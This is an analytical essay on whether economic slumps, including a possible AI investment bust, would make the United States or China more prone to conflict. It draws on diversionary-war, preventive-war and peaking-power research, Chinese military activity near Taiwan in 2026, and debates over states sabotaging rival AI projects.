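Carter found that presidents direct hostile words at historical rivals. Leaders facing unrest tend to avoid traditional adversaries when they use force, according to research described in Peace Science Digest. These findings fit together fairly well, though the comparison is loose because the two studies measure trouble at home differently. Together, they suggest that an American slump would bring harsher speeches about China, probably some new trade controls, and a somewhat greater risk of military action against a smaller country.

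The risk would be different if China moved first. Approval of Jimmy Carter and George W. Bush rose sharply after attacks on Americans, and politicians of both parties would be much more likely to support a president if Chinese forces had hit US ships or aircraft. A president facing an economic slump would have a political reason to respond strongly, or at least to avoid looking weak, even if he had never wanted the crisis. The rise in approval might not last until an election. Carter's approval rose by 26 points in late 1979, but the economy went into recession in 1980 and he lost that November.

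## How China has acted in hard times

American politicians and analysts often predict that China would start a confrontation if its economy did badly. In August 2023 President Joe Biden called China's economic problems a "ticking time bomb" that might lead its leaders to "do bad things". *The myth of Chinese diversionary war* (Fravel, 2023) collects similar predictions. Richard Haass, a former president of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought that a slowdown might push the government towards more aggressive nationalism and a faster effort to take control of Taiwan. Michael Beckley and Hal Brands, who worry more generally about rising powers whose growth is ending, expected China to pursue expansion. In 2015 Robert Blackwill and Kurt Campbell suggested that Xi might escalate disputes with Japan or in the South China Sea to distract from the economy.

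Carpenter (2015), in *Could China's Economic Troubles Spark a War?*, explained the reasoning behind such predictions. Since the late 1970s the Communist Party has offered the public rising living standards in return for not challenging its rule. If the Party can no longer deliver growth, it needs another source of support, and nationalism is the obvious one. Carpenter thought Beijing might avoid deliberately provoking a major crisis, because war would endanger its exports. But he expected very hardline policies towards Taiwan, the South China Sea and the islands China disputes with Japan, any of which could lead to war by miscalculation.

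Carpenter was writing during a crash in which Shanghai share prices fell by almost 45% between June 2015 and February 2016. The government concentrated on steadying the markets and stopping money from leaving the country. Xi made a state visit to Washington that September. In November he met Taiwan's president, Ma Ying-jeou, in the first meeting between the leaders of the two sides since 1949. China kept building on artificial islands in the South China Sea, but it had started that work well before the crash. Carpenter's prediction therefore failed on Taiwan and is hard to judge on the South China Sea. The crash was also a weak test, because the economy still grew by about 7% in 2015.

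### Unrest and foreign policy since 1949

China has been through much worse than 2015. In 1958 Mao Zedong began the Great Leap Forward, a campaign of forced industrialisation that wrecked the economy and caused a famine in which tens of millions of people died. Tibetans revolted at about the same time, and the Dalai Lama fled to India. The government had a strong motive to divert attention with a foreign conflict, but in 1960 it signed non-aggression treaties with several neighbours and offered to swap territorial claims with India. Between 1960 and 1963 it settled disputed borders with six states, giving up some of its claims.

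The government also became more conciliatory abroad after 1989, when growth slowed sharply and the army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader, told officials to stay calm. From 1990 to 1992 China normalised relations with Indonesia, Singapore, South Korea and Vietnam, and made border compromises with Laos, Vietnam and the Soviet Union. Western sanctions after the killings gave it another reason to improve relations with other countries, so unrest at home probably does not fully explain the shift.

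Two cases are harder for Fravel to explain. The first came in 1969, during the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, when Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on Zhenbao, a disputed river island. The Party historian Danhui Li thinks Mao authorised the attack to unite the Party and end the radical phase of the Cultural Revolution at a congress that April. Fravel replies that a leader who wanted a diversion would have acted in 1967, when the unrest was worse, and that between 1967 and the ambush the Soviet Union had doubled its troops on the border and invaded Czechoslovakia. The Soviet threat is a good explanation for the ambush, but Fravel's point about 1967 is only a partial rebuttal of Li, because a leader who wants a crisis to help him end an upheaval would start it near the end.

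The other case is China's shelling of Kinmen, an island held by Taiwan, in 1958. Fravel wrote in an earlier article that this was perhaps the only clear case in which radical politics at home made China belligerent. He cited the political scientist Thomas Christensen, who argues that Mao used the tension to mobilise people for the Great Leap Forward. The famine had not yet begun, so the shelling is an example of a leader using conflict to launch an ambitious programme rather than to escape a slump.

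Other research on China's behaviour at sea mostly agrees with Fravel. Foreign Affairs' *Don't Panic About Taiwan* (2023) describes a study by the political scientist Andrew Chubb, who found that between 1970 and 2015 Chinese leaders tended to be less aggressive in maritime disputes during internal strife. They became more assertive mainly because they had new capabilities and wanted to block what they saw as challenges.

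### Why an insecure government might compromise

Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005) offers an explanation he calls "diversionary peace". A government with a territorial dispute can threaten or use force, offer a compromise, or simply keep making its claim. Keeping the claim usually has the fewest drawbacks, since war is risky and giving up land is unpopular. But it also keeps relations with the neighbour bad, which does more harm when the government is in trouble and the neighbour could help.

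Suppose China's leaders would lose 5 points of support by compromising over a border valley, and 3 points by staying on bad terms with the neighbour. They would keep the claim. Then a revolt begins in the region next to the border, and the rebels shelter on the other side. If the neighbour's help in closing the border is worth another 4 points, the leaders would now lose 7 points by staying on bad terms, and a compromise makes sense. A threatened government might also want more trade, foreign recognition, or the money it would otherwise spend on defending the border. It may also want to remove any temptation for neighbours to exploit its problems.

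By Fravel's count, China had 23 territorial disputes after 1949 and settled 17 of them by 2005, usually accepting less than half of the contested land. He links many of these compromises to four episodes: the Tibetan revolt, the failure of the Great Leap Forward, the aftermath of Tiananmen and separatist violence in Xinjiang. In his companion study, *Power Shifts and Escalation*, he counts six disputes in which China used force. These differ from the six left unsettled, since they include disputes such as the Soviet border, where China fought over Zhenbao and later reached a settlement.

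This record is better evidence about remote borders than about Taiwan. Most of the compromises involved frontier regions where ethnic minorities live and a neighbour could help the government keep control. The six disputes still open in 2005 included Taiwan and three groups of islands, where neither condition holds. An AI investment bust or a wave of property defaults would also differ from a revolt. The United States could still offer things that a Chinese government in a slump would want, such as access to the US market or looser chip controls. If Fravel's explanation also applies to economic slumps, one in China could lead to a trade deal, though probably not to concessions on Taiwan.

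### A weak China may react more sharply

Fravel thinks an economic slump in China could be dangerous. Chinese analysts use the phrase *neiyou waihuan*, which describes how internal troubles invite outside aggression, for the century after the 1840s, when foreign powers took land and privileges from a declining dynasty. Later leaders have feared a repeat. Fravel argues that in hard times they are quicker to see a foreign government's actions as an attempt to exploit them, and that they sometimes use force to show that it will not work.

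Fravel's main example is China's 1962 war with India. India had been strengthening its positions along the disputed border, including opposite Tibet, while China faced famine and had bad relations with both superpowers. A senior Chinese general said India saw China as "weak and easily bullied". Mao attacked in October to destroy the new positions and correct that impression. China had offered India a deal in 1960, during the same crisis, and Fravel argues that it went to war two years later because India seemed to be taking advantage of its troubles.

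In September 2012 the Japanese government bought three of the islands that Japan calls the Senkaku and China the Diaoyu. China began regular patrols in the surrounding waters, allowed anti-Japanese protests in many cities and froze high-level relations for several years. The Party was preparing for a contentious leadership change, and Fravel thinks its leaders believed that Japan was exploiting the moment. China's economy was growing by nearly 8% a year, so this case supports the claim about political insecurity more than any claim about economic slumps.

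Fravel's warning that China may overreact to challenges in hard times matters as much as his denial that it starts conflicts to divert attention from domestic problems. Mao's motive in 1962 was deterrence, but that made India no safer. If diversion were the main danger, other governments could do little except make sure that China would lose. If the danger is overreaction, their own behaviour affects the risk. Suppose that rivals challenge China in 20 out of 100 normal years and it answers one challenge in ten with force, which makes two clashes. If a slump led China to use force against three challenges in ten, there would be six clashes in 100 slump years. But if rivals held back and challenged it in only five of those years, there would be 1.5 on average, slightly fewer than in normal times.

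Rivals may well press their advantage during a slump. Brookings' *Domestic repression and international aggression*, written during the first US-China trade war, called that war "opportune" for the United States because a sluggish Chinese economy would make Xi concede more. Fravel thinks such pressure could easily backfire. The historical cases suggest that both could be right. When China was weak, it compromised with neighbours that offered it something in return, and it fought one that seemed to be pushing forward. American pressure might therefore win concessions if it came with a clear offer, but without one it might look like the bullying that Mao attacked India to stop.

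In the AI rivalry, American officials may challenge China without knowing it. New chip controls and arms sales to Taiwan take months or years to prepare, and some would be announced during a Chinese slump by chance. Chinese leaders who expect foreigners to exploit their weakness might think the timing was deliberate.

### Evidence that China does divert

The main evidence against Fravel comes from Erin Baggott Carter's *Diversionary aggression in Chinese foreign policy* (2019), a Brookings Institution paper. It argues that Chinese leaders pick quarrels with the United States to protect themselves from rivals inside the Party, not from the public. In Carter's account, a quarrel with foreigners makes a leader more popular, and a popular leader is dangerous to overthrow.

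Carter tested this by using the Shanghai stock market to measure how content the elite was. In the 1990s the Party gave loyal officials senior posts at state companies that were about to list their shares, and these officials could buy shares cheaply beforehand. Falling share prices therefore hurt the elite far more than the public. Only 9% of Chinese households owned Shanghai shares in 2011, and Carter found no link between the market and growth, inflation or unemployment.

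Carter read about 10,000 pages of historical material and recorded more than 3,000 interactions between the two governments from 1990 to 2010, dated to the day. China was twice as likely to start a dispute with the United States when Shanghai shares fell by 5% to 15%. Falls of that size happened in about three months of every year. She accounted for economic conditions, major political meetings and recent conflict, and estimated that diversion might explain up to 40% of the conflict that China started with the United States.

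That 40% is probably too high. Suppose China starts one dispute a month in the nine calm months of a year and two a month in the three months when shares fall. Six of the year's 15 disputes, or 40%, then come in the bad months. But three of those six would have happened anyway at the normal rate, so falling shares would account for only three of the 15, or 20%. Carter may have reached her figure another way, but a doubled risk in a quarter of all months cannot explain much more than a fifth of the total.

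China's behavior in 2010 is an example of these disputes. Shanghai shares lost a third of their value between January and July. In March, Chinese officials lectured American visitors about China's rights in the South China Sea, which they called a national priority. Jon Huntsman, the US ambassador, told Washington that China would "stomp around and carry a small stick". When the market steadied in July, China accepted an old invitation for President Hu Jintao to visit Washington, restored military exchanges and said that it had never formally called the South China Sea a "core interest". Carter found this pattern throughout her data. In the month after a diversionary dispute, China's diplomacy with the United States increased fourfold, nearly all of it in private.

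Carter and Fravel may both be right, because they measure different things. Fravel looks for crises and wars and finds almost none that were diversions. Most of what Carter describes is harsh talk and obstruction that ends within a few months. The level of escalation matters here, as it does for American presidents. Leaders in both countries seem to find it easier to satisfy a demand for scapegoats with words than with force.

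Her finding still matters for an AI bust. A fall in Chinese AI shares would do little harm to most households, but Carter's mechanism depends on harm to the people at the top, many of whom may own such shares. The first effect of a bust on Chinese foreign policy could be several months of public hostility to the United States. The danger would come from the American response. If US officials mistook this show of hostility for a real attempt to change the balance of power and responded with new military deployments, Xi would find it hard to back down in front of an audience he had just stirred up. Carter advises the United States to wait a few months and see whether the hostility fades.

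The study's data end two years before Xi took power and cover ordinary market falls rather than collapses. Some of the disputes may have caused the market falls, although daily data make it easier to see which came first.

*Domestic repression and international aggression* starts from the same premise as Carter, that many in the Party elite resented Xi's concentration of power, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Those critics wanted the government to fix problems at home before confronting other countries, so a confrontation would give them another reason to oppose him. A skirmish with Vietnam or the Philippines would be too small to distract anyone, while a fight with Taiwan or Japan could end in defeat for an army that last fought a war in 1979. The one exception would be a formal declaration of independence by Taiwan, which could unite the Party's factions behind a war.

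China's most severe recent shock is another difficulty for Fravel. The economy shrank by 6.8% in the first quarter of 2020 as Covid-19 spread. In June, China imposed a national security law on Hong Kong, and its soldiers fought Indian troops in the Galwan Valley, killing 20. Bishop's *To Understand China's Aggressive Foreign Policy, Look at Its Domestic Politics* linked that year's aggressive turn to internal politics. Fravel's explanation also fits, because India had been building roads near the disputed border, as it had been strengthening positions there in 1962. Nobody outside the leadership can yet say which motive mattered more, but the slump did not make China cautious.

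### What control of the media and protest changes

Fravel argues that China rarely needs a diversion mainly because its government controls the public well enough to have little reason to fear it. The government censors the news, tells the media what to report and can stop most protests quickly. In November 2022 people in many cities demonstrated against strict Covid-19 rules, but the protests lasted only a few days, partly because police used mobile phone data to find participants. The government also tolerates many local protests about matters such as land, which help it identify bad officials without threatening the Party.

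Control also makes a small diversion less risky. Officials can allow anti-foreign protests, as they did in 2012, and end them when they become inconvenient. They can report a confrontation as a success whatever the outcome. In the worked gamble, this would raise L, the leader's chance of surviving a defeat, as long as the defeat was small enough to hide. Officials might be able to hide a lost skirmish near a reef, but not a failed attack on Taiwan.

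None of this protects Xi from other powerful people in the Party, who know more than the newspapers print, so Carter's version of the theory is more plausible for China than the usual one, in which a leader fears voters or crowds. Under that version, purges and signs of disagreement at the top would be more informative to outside analysts than unemployment.

Morris, M'Ba and Ho (2026), in *PLA Watch #27*, report that a Party meeting in October 2026 confirmed the expulsion of 16 senior military officers, including Zhang Youxia, formerly one of the country's most powerful generals. The purge might mean that Xi feels threatened, which would make diversion more likely under Carter's theory. But it also removed commanders with extensive operational experience, which gives him a reason to avoid any test of the armed forces.

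### Flights near Taiwan in 2026

Chinese growth slowed over the past year while Taiwan's defence ministry counted the military aircraft that flew near the island each day, which allows a small test of how China acts in hard times. Connell (2026) gives monthly figures for these sorties, each of which is one flight by one aircraft, in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, published by the Taiwan Security Monitor at George Mason University.

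| 2026 | Sorties each month | Total | China's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 270, 190, 173 | 633 | 5.0% |
| April–June | 229, 274, 208 | 711 | 4.3% |
| July–September | 260, 173, 255 | 688 | 4.5% |
| October–November | 232, 294 | 526 (two months) | Not yet known |

At first sight, these figures support the prediction that China becomes more aggressive when its economy is weak. Sorties were highest in the quarter with the slowest growth and lowest in the quarter with the fastest. The three points lie almost exactly on a straight line, with about 11 more sorties for every tenth of a percentage point of lower growth.

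Three quarters are weak evidence, however. They can be ranked in only six ways, so growth and flights would line up in this order one time in six even if they were unrelated. The differences are also small. The busiest quarter had 78 more sorties than the quietest, fewer than the 111 Taiwan counted in the first four days of November. And growth of 4.3% instead of 5.0% is a slowdown rather than a shock, so even a real pattern would be little evidence of how China acts in a slump.

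Weather and holidays change sortie counts by similar amounts. Connell's *Strait Snapshot, October 2026 Update* records seven days that month with no aircraft, three during a national holiday and four as a typhoon approached. China flew about ten sorties a day on the other days, so the empty days could have lowered the October total by nearly 70.

Chinese flights near Taiwan fell by almost half between late 2024 and late 2026, while China's growth slowed. Taiwan counted 963 sorties in October and November 2024, in a quarter when China's economy grew by 5.4%. It counted 720 in the same two months of 2025 and 526 in 2026. November 2026 was the busiest month of that year, but its count was still 27% below that of November 2025.

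Politics explains some of the drop better than the economy does. In October 2024 China held a large exercise around Taiwan four days after President Lai Ching-te's National Day speech, which it regarded as a provocation. In October 2026 it answered his speech only with official statements. Reactions like the one in 2024 fit Fravel's account, in which China responds to perceived challenges, better than they fit diversion. China may also have moved some of its effort elsewhere. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, noted a small drop late in 2025, in a year when China's recorded operations in the South China Sea reached a new high of 163.

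### The naval surge and the quiet summit

Flight counts also did not capture the largest military event of the autumn, because it took place mostly at sea. According to Taiwanese security officials, China had more than 100 naval and coast guard vessels in the region at one point in early November, more than in its last named exercise around Taiwan. AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026) reports one official's view that this was a single exercise, which included simulated attacks on Taiwanese cities. The official thought China was trying to frighten Taiwan and other governments before the November summits without provoking a diplomatic response.

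Yang (2026), in the CSIS analysis *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't*, concluded that the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. The movements of the aircraft carrier Liaoning fit that conclusion. Its group left for the western Pacific in mid-October, about three weeks before the peak, and seems to have circled the Philippines. Li (2026), in *Liaoning carrier group expands operations in western Pacific*, published in the state-backed newspaper Global Times, described the voyage as part of the navy's annual training plan. A foreign intelligence source told Reuters that China normally holds drills late in the year, when the weather is calmer. But the Taiwanese official pointed out that ships from three of China's regional commands had worked together, which suggests at least some central planning.

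Whichever account is right, the surge would work poorly as a diversion. Carter herself says that a diversionary act must be visible to ordinary Chinese people, and she regards patrols and other actions out of public view as more likely to be real attempts to change the balance of power. Beijing announced the carrier's training voyage but no exercise, and Connell found no statement from the Chinese command responsible for Taiwan about any of its five joint air and sea patrols in October. A leader trying to rally the public would have publicised the ships. The limited publicity makes trouble in Beijing a less likely explanation for the deployment, and perhaps gives more reason to worry about what the navy is preparing to do.

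The pressure then dropped in November, when China hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen and Xi met Trump there. From 14 to 20 November, Taiwan counted an average of four aircraft a day, compared with about 12 a day during the rest of the month. It reported no Chinese coast guard incursions from 13 to 29 November. A government hosting foreign leaders has reason to avoid an incident, and Taiwan was also a participant in the summit. On 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections, no Chinese aircraft appeared.

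The flights had already resumed by then. On 21 November, the day after the quiet week ended, Taiwan counted 24 aircraft in another joint patrol. The patrol came two days after the new American chip rule took effect, but China flew four such patrols in November, so the timing is weak evidence of a link between the two.

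## Fear of decline and the rival's opportunity

If a government's leaders expect a slump to leave the country weaker for years, they may prefer to fight while they still have a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. The rival may also see a reason to act quickly, because its struggling opponent could recover. Neither motive depends on a leader's standing with voters or Party rivals, so approval ratings and purges are poor guides to both.

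### Why a weakening state might fight now

The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between Europe's great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. This is puzzling, because both sides would save money and lives by agreeing to a division that reflects their chances of winning. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains that they may fail to agree because of a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous, but once it is stronger it will have a reason to demand more, and no court can enforce its promise. The declining state may therefore fight now because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion.

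Suppose two states share a prize worth 1 a year, and the winner of a war keeps the prize for good. The weakening state would win a war today with chance p, and a war in any later year with chance p′. War costs it c a year, and it gives next year's gains d times the weight of this year's. If it fights now, it expects p − c a year. If it waits, the most it can get is the whole prize this year and p′ − c in every later year, because by then its rival will concede only enough to avoid a war. Fighting is better when

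p − dp′ > (1 − d)(1 + c)

With d = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.11. A state with a 60% chance of winning today stays at peace if it expects that chance to fall to 55%, because the left-hand side is 0.6 − 0.495 = 0.105. It fights if it expects a fall to 50%, because the left-hand side is then 0.15. Over all future years, fighting is worth 5 to this state, while waiting is worth 5.05 if its chance falls to 55% and 4.6 if it falls to 50%.

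Here, a drop of a few percentage points in the weakening state's chance of winning is enough to make it prefer war, because the stronger state sets all the later terms. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, instead lets the weakening state propose the terms. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, that state's chance of winning must fall from 60% to about 43% before it prefers to fight. Its choice therefore depends heavily on how hard it expects its rival to press its advantage.

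Powell's general result is that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides save by avoiding war. Slumps rarely shift power that fast. If China's growth fell from 4.5% to 2.5% for ten years, its economy would end up about 18% smaller than it would otherwise have been, a relative loss of less than 2% a year. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) say that economic shifts large and rapid enough to cause preventive war are exceedingly rare.

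Nuclear weapons make preventive war even rarer. In the worked example, a state with a 60% chance of winning would not fight if war cost it half the prize or more each year, even if it expected to lose every later war. A nuclear exchange would cost far more. As with diversion, smaller steps such as imposing a quarantine or seizing a reef are more plausible than war.

Fearon also argues that a rising state can avoid an attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength, as European powers once did when they compensated each other with territory. A country with a growing lead in AI might sell chips to its rival. But such concessions can hurt the state that makes them. Powell gives the example of Czechoslovakia in 1938, where conceding a source of military power weakened one side in the next round of negotiation. If an American president loosened chip controls during a slump in return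 for Chinese purchases, Chinese developers would still have the chips after the American economy recovered.

### Waiting, and windows that close

A fast-growing rival has little reason to attack yet. The economics writer Noah Smith made this point in 2023, in Noahpinion's *China's slowdown and the incentives for war*, by comparing war to cutting down a forest. The owner of a fast-growing forest should wait, because there will be more wood next year. Once growth is too slow to justify waiting, the owner should cut. When China grew by 10% a year and the United States by 2%, waiting ten years would have more than doubled China's economy relative to America's. At 4.5% and 2.3%, waiting ten years would add only about 24%.

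Smith thought that waiting had meanwhile become riskier for China, because Xi was 70 and China's neighbours might form a stronger alliance against it. The slowdown also left China with less foreign investment to lose in a war, and war production could employ some of its unemployed young people. Youth unemployment was above 21% when the government stopped publishing the figure that summer. Smith still considered war a very foolish choice for China, and he was describing a change in its incentives rather than predicting a war.

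By this reasoning, a long American slump should make Chinese leaders more patient, since they would gain more from each year of waiting. A short one could make them less patient. Suppose they thought China had a 60% chance of winning a fight over Taiwan while Washington was distracted, and a 50% chance after it recovered. The same odds led to war in the worked example, although here the healthy state is the one in a hurry.

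However, the United States would have about as many submarines and missiles in the second year of a recession as before it. China's chances would therefore look better to its leaders mainly if they believed that a president facing rising unemployment would not use those weapons, and that belief could easily be wrong.

Historical evidence only weakly supports the fear that rivals will exploit a great power's decline. *Graceful Decline* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) compared 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power lost ground quickly to others. The declining powers often retrenched, and this often worked. Defense One (2018), describing the same scholars' research, reported that other states did not generally see declining powers as attractive targets, perhaps because those powers avoided fights they might lose. Declining powers also tended to win the conflicts they started. These declines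 were lasting, so a rival might find a two-year slump more tempting, or not worth exploiting.

### Powers that stop rising

Beckley, whose prediction of Chinese expansion Fravel disputes, thinks the most dangerous states are those between boom and decline. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that a long period of fast growth gives a country the means to challenge others, and a long slowdown then gives it the motive. A declining power often has to retrench to stay solvent and a booming one can wait, but a peaking power has large forces, high expectations and a reason to act soon.

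Beckley examined every fast-growing great power that went through a long slowdown in the past 150 years. His summary, *The Dangers of Peak China* (2023), reports that none of them mellowed and that most cracked down on dissent at home while expanding abroad. His earlier paper, *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, selected countries that grew by at least 3.5% a year for a decade and whose average growth then fell by at least half over the next decade. Nearly a dozen cases qualified.

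| Country and period | What it did as growth slowed |
|---|---|
| United States, late 19th century | Raised tariffs, built a large navy, fought Spain and annexed territory |
| Russia, around 1900 | Occupied Manchuria and parts of Korea |
| Germany and Japan, between the world wars | Conquered neighbouring countries |
| France, 1970s | Began a dozen military interventions in Africa over two decades |
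| Japan, 1970s | Invested heavily abroad and patrolled sea lanes up to 1,000 miles out |
| Russia, after 2009 | Pressed neighbours to join its trade bloc, then annexed Crimea |

Beckley thinks the expansion is less violent when foreign markets are open, because a country can then trade its way out of trouble, as Japan did in the 1970s. He also expects more violence from governments that own or depend on big companies, because they are more likely to use force on those companies' behalf. In his earlier paper, all five state-dominated economies that faced closing markets turned to military coercion or conquest. He regards China, which has a state-dominated economy and faces rising trade barriers, as a high-risk case.

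His definition of expansion covers both Japan's purchases of foreign companies and the invasion of Poland, so an average across his cases gives little idea of how likely war is. The study also includes only countries that slowed down, so it cannot show that the slowdown caused the expansion. If powers that kept growing expanded just as often, slowing down would explain nothing. The same problem applies to China in the 2010s. Its growth fell by more than half and it became more assertive at sea, but new capabilities could also explain the assertiveness, as Chubb's study of maritime disputes suggested.

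Other critics doubt that Chinese leaders believe their country has peaked. According to China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet*, there is no public evidence that they do, and the theory needs such evidence because leaders who expect to keep rising have no reason to rush. Xi told American executives in March 2024 that China would not peak, but he would probably have said so whatever he believed. The essay offers better evidence from private conversations with Chinese officials and policy experts, most of whom thought the West was declining.

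Vasilis Trigkas, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, was harsher in his review of *Danger Zone* (Brands and Beckley, 2022), a book that makes a similar argument. He pointed out that the IMF and others expected China to keep growing about twice as fast as the United States. He also objected that the book treats ancient Athens as a peaking power, an idea he could not find in Thucydides, the main source for the war between Athens and Sparta. He worried most that the United States would surround China with bases to deter an attack China was not planning, and so provoke one.

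### Japan and the fear of losing trade

Responsible Statecraft (2022) summarised Brands and Beckley's claim that Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 began wars they knew they had only a slim chance of winning. Starting such a war can be rational under the condition above. With the same d and c, a state with a 30% chance of winning today will fight if it expects that chance to fall below about 21%. Japan expected its chance to fall because of a loss of trade.

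The political scientist Dale Copeland built a theory on this idea in *Economic Interdependence and War*, the subject of a roundtable on H-Diplo/ISSF. Some scholars think trade prevents war because both sides profit from it, and others think it causes war by making states vulnerable. Copeland argues that it can do either, depending on whether a state expects the trade to continue. A country that relies on imports has good reason to keep the peace while it expects to keep receiving them, but if it expects its suppliers to cut it off, it has reason to seize what it needs.

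Japan depended on foreign raw materials and on silk and cloth exports. The Depression cut its exports sharply, and other countries raised tariffs. In September 1931 Japanese army officers, acting without their government's approval, began the conquest of Manchuria, a region of China with coal, iron and farmland. Full-scale war with China followed in 1937 and used a great deal of oil, most of which came from the United States.

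In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, and on 26 July the United States froze Japanese assets, which in effect cut off trade and oil. Japan expected its fuel oil to run out in two years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. To restore its oil supply, Japan would have had to leave its alliance with Germany and Italy and withdraw its forces from China and Indochina. Every month of waiting weakened its navy. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

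The slump explains Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931 better than its attack on the United States in 1941. Japan recovered from the Depression faster than most countries, and Monteiro and Debs count both Japan and Germany as rising powers when they went to war. They argue that a dominant state cannot credibly promise not to use its economic power to hold a weaker one back. The weaker state may fight, even against poor odds, if the restrictions would reduce its growth more than a war would. Lehmann (2009) found that the oil embargo was deliberate and grew out of an American policy that dated from soon after the First World War. If so, Japan was right to expect the United States to use its economic power against it.

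Expectations are hard to measure, a weakness in Copeland's theory that is easy to miss in the Japanese case. A historian who knows that a war followed can easily find pessimistic memos. Monteiro and Debs cite the complaint that such theories do not trace expectations to objective features of the world. The Law & Liberty review treats the theory as a way to raise questions about why wars happen rather than as a model to test. Snyder's (2015) review, *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, compares the book's argument with the historical record.

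China is much less exposed than Japan was. China was the top trading partner of 93 economies, according to China Leadership Monitor, and no single supplier could stop its armed forces within two years by cutting off exports. Losing sales during an American recession would worry Chinese leaders less than losing access to the American market, because demand usually returns. A repeat of the 1930s, with a slump abroad followed by tariffs that Chinese leaders expected to be permanent, would be more dangerous.

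### Who would gain from an American AI bust

Fear of decline and the rival's opportunity both depend on which country would come out ahead in AI after a shock. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could. American companies short of money would raise their prices and look for safer customers, above all the military. The Pentagon had already given AI contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in summer 2025. Chinese developers, who have a mix of state and private funding and favour smaller, cheaper models, could then take the markets American companies had abandoned, especially in developing countries. Governments that built Chinese AI into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch.

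Pranoy Jainendran, writing for the think tank ORF Middle East, expects a bust to give China a window to become the leading technological power, speed up the move away from the dollar, and weaken American alliances in Asia. He thinks Chinese leaders would then press their claims to Taiwan and the South China Sea harder. He does not explain how a fall in technology shares would weaken the US Navy, and several of the steps he predicts might not happen.

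Both articles also rely on the view that language models were close to their limits. Models have improved rapidly since, so a bust would now more likely come from costs exceeding revenue than from the technology stalling. In that case, customers would still want the product after the bust.

A bust also leaves usable infrastructure behind. Telecoms companies went bankrupt after the dotcom boom, but the fibre-optic cables they had laid stayed in the ground, and later internet companies used them cheaply. If a $30,000 chip sold for $10,000 in a glut, a developer with $1 billion could buy 100,000 instead of about 33,000. Shareholders and lenders would have taken the loss, and most of the computing power would still be in the United States. The comparison is imperfect because cables last for decades and a leading chip is outdated within about five years, though buildings and power connections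 last much longer than chips.

Spending might also stay well above its 2024 level after a bust. If the four largest American spenders cut their 2026 plans in half, they would still spend up to $360 billion a year. The United States would probably lose some of its lead in the strongest models and a larger part of its share of foreign markets, where price matters most. Chinese companies have been winning customers with lower prices even without a bust.

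### A slump in China

A Chinese slump would probably hurt Chinese AI less than an American bust would hurt American AI. Xi has promoted "new quality productive forces", a strategy of growth through advanced technology, and a government that sees AI as the way out of slow growth is likely to cut AI spending last. Private investors and indebted local governments would pull back sooner, so start-ups would suffer more than the large companies Beijing favours.

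If China's leadership were relying on AI to restore growth, new American limits on chips would look like an attempt to make the slump permanent. Copeland, and Monteiro and Debs, worry about this situation, which could arise even if American officials meant only to slow China's military programmes. Chips are a looser constraint on China than oil was on Japan, because the chips China already has keep working and it can make others itself.

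### When an expected AI lead could motivate sabotage

The model above assumes that power shifts gradually, which might not be true with AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's reasoning to argue that war is a significant risk before advanced AI arrives, mainly because of the commitment problem. If a state expected a rival's AI to cut its chance of winning from 60% to 20%, the left-hand side of the condition would be 0.42, almost four times the threshold. The state would also find it hard to believe any promise by the rival to use its advantage kindly.

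In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that this danger could be a source of stability. They claim that no great power would let a rival be the first and only one to get superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres, and the expectation of sabotage would deter everyone from trying. The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

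Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work, because governments cannot easily see how far a rival has progressed or be sure that an attack would do more than delay it. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everybody can recognize a missile launch. No comparable event marks the point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, so one government could attack over a training run that the other considered routine.

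Whether a government sabotages its rival therefore depends heavily on its estimate of the rival's progress. Suppose Chinese leaders think that they would lose 50 points from a decisive American lead, that sabotage has a 40% chance of preventing it, and that sabotage has a 10% chance of starting a war in which they would lose 100 points. If they put the chance of such a lead at 30%, the expected benefit of sabotage is 0.3 × 0.4 × 50 = 6 points and the expected loss from war is 0.1 × 100 = 10, so they hold back. At 60%, the expected benefit rises to 12 points, and they go ahead.

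An American AI bust would lower that estimate and so make Chinese sabotage less likely, at least for a few years. A Chinese slump that left Chinese developers short of money while American ones kept advancing would raise it. American officials would make the same estimate about China, and after a bust at home they might find the result more worrying. But if Chatham House is right that struggling American companies would turn to the military for money, the bust would reassure Beijing less, because more of the data centres still running would be doing military work.

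## What a slump would change around Taiwan

US intelligence agencies judged in their March 2026 annual threat assessment that Chinese leaders had no plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and no fixed date for unification. The Pentagon had told Congress in December 2025 that China expected to be able to fight and win a war over the island by the end of 2027. The two judgements are compatible because a government can prepare for a war without intending to start one. A slump would probably affect China's intentions long before it affected the size of its navy.

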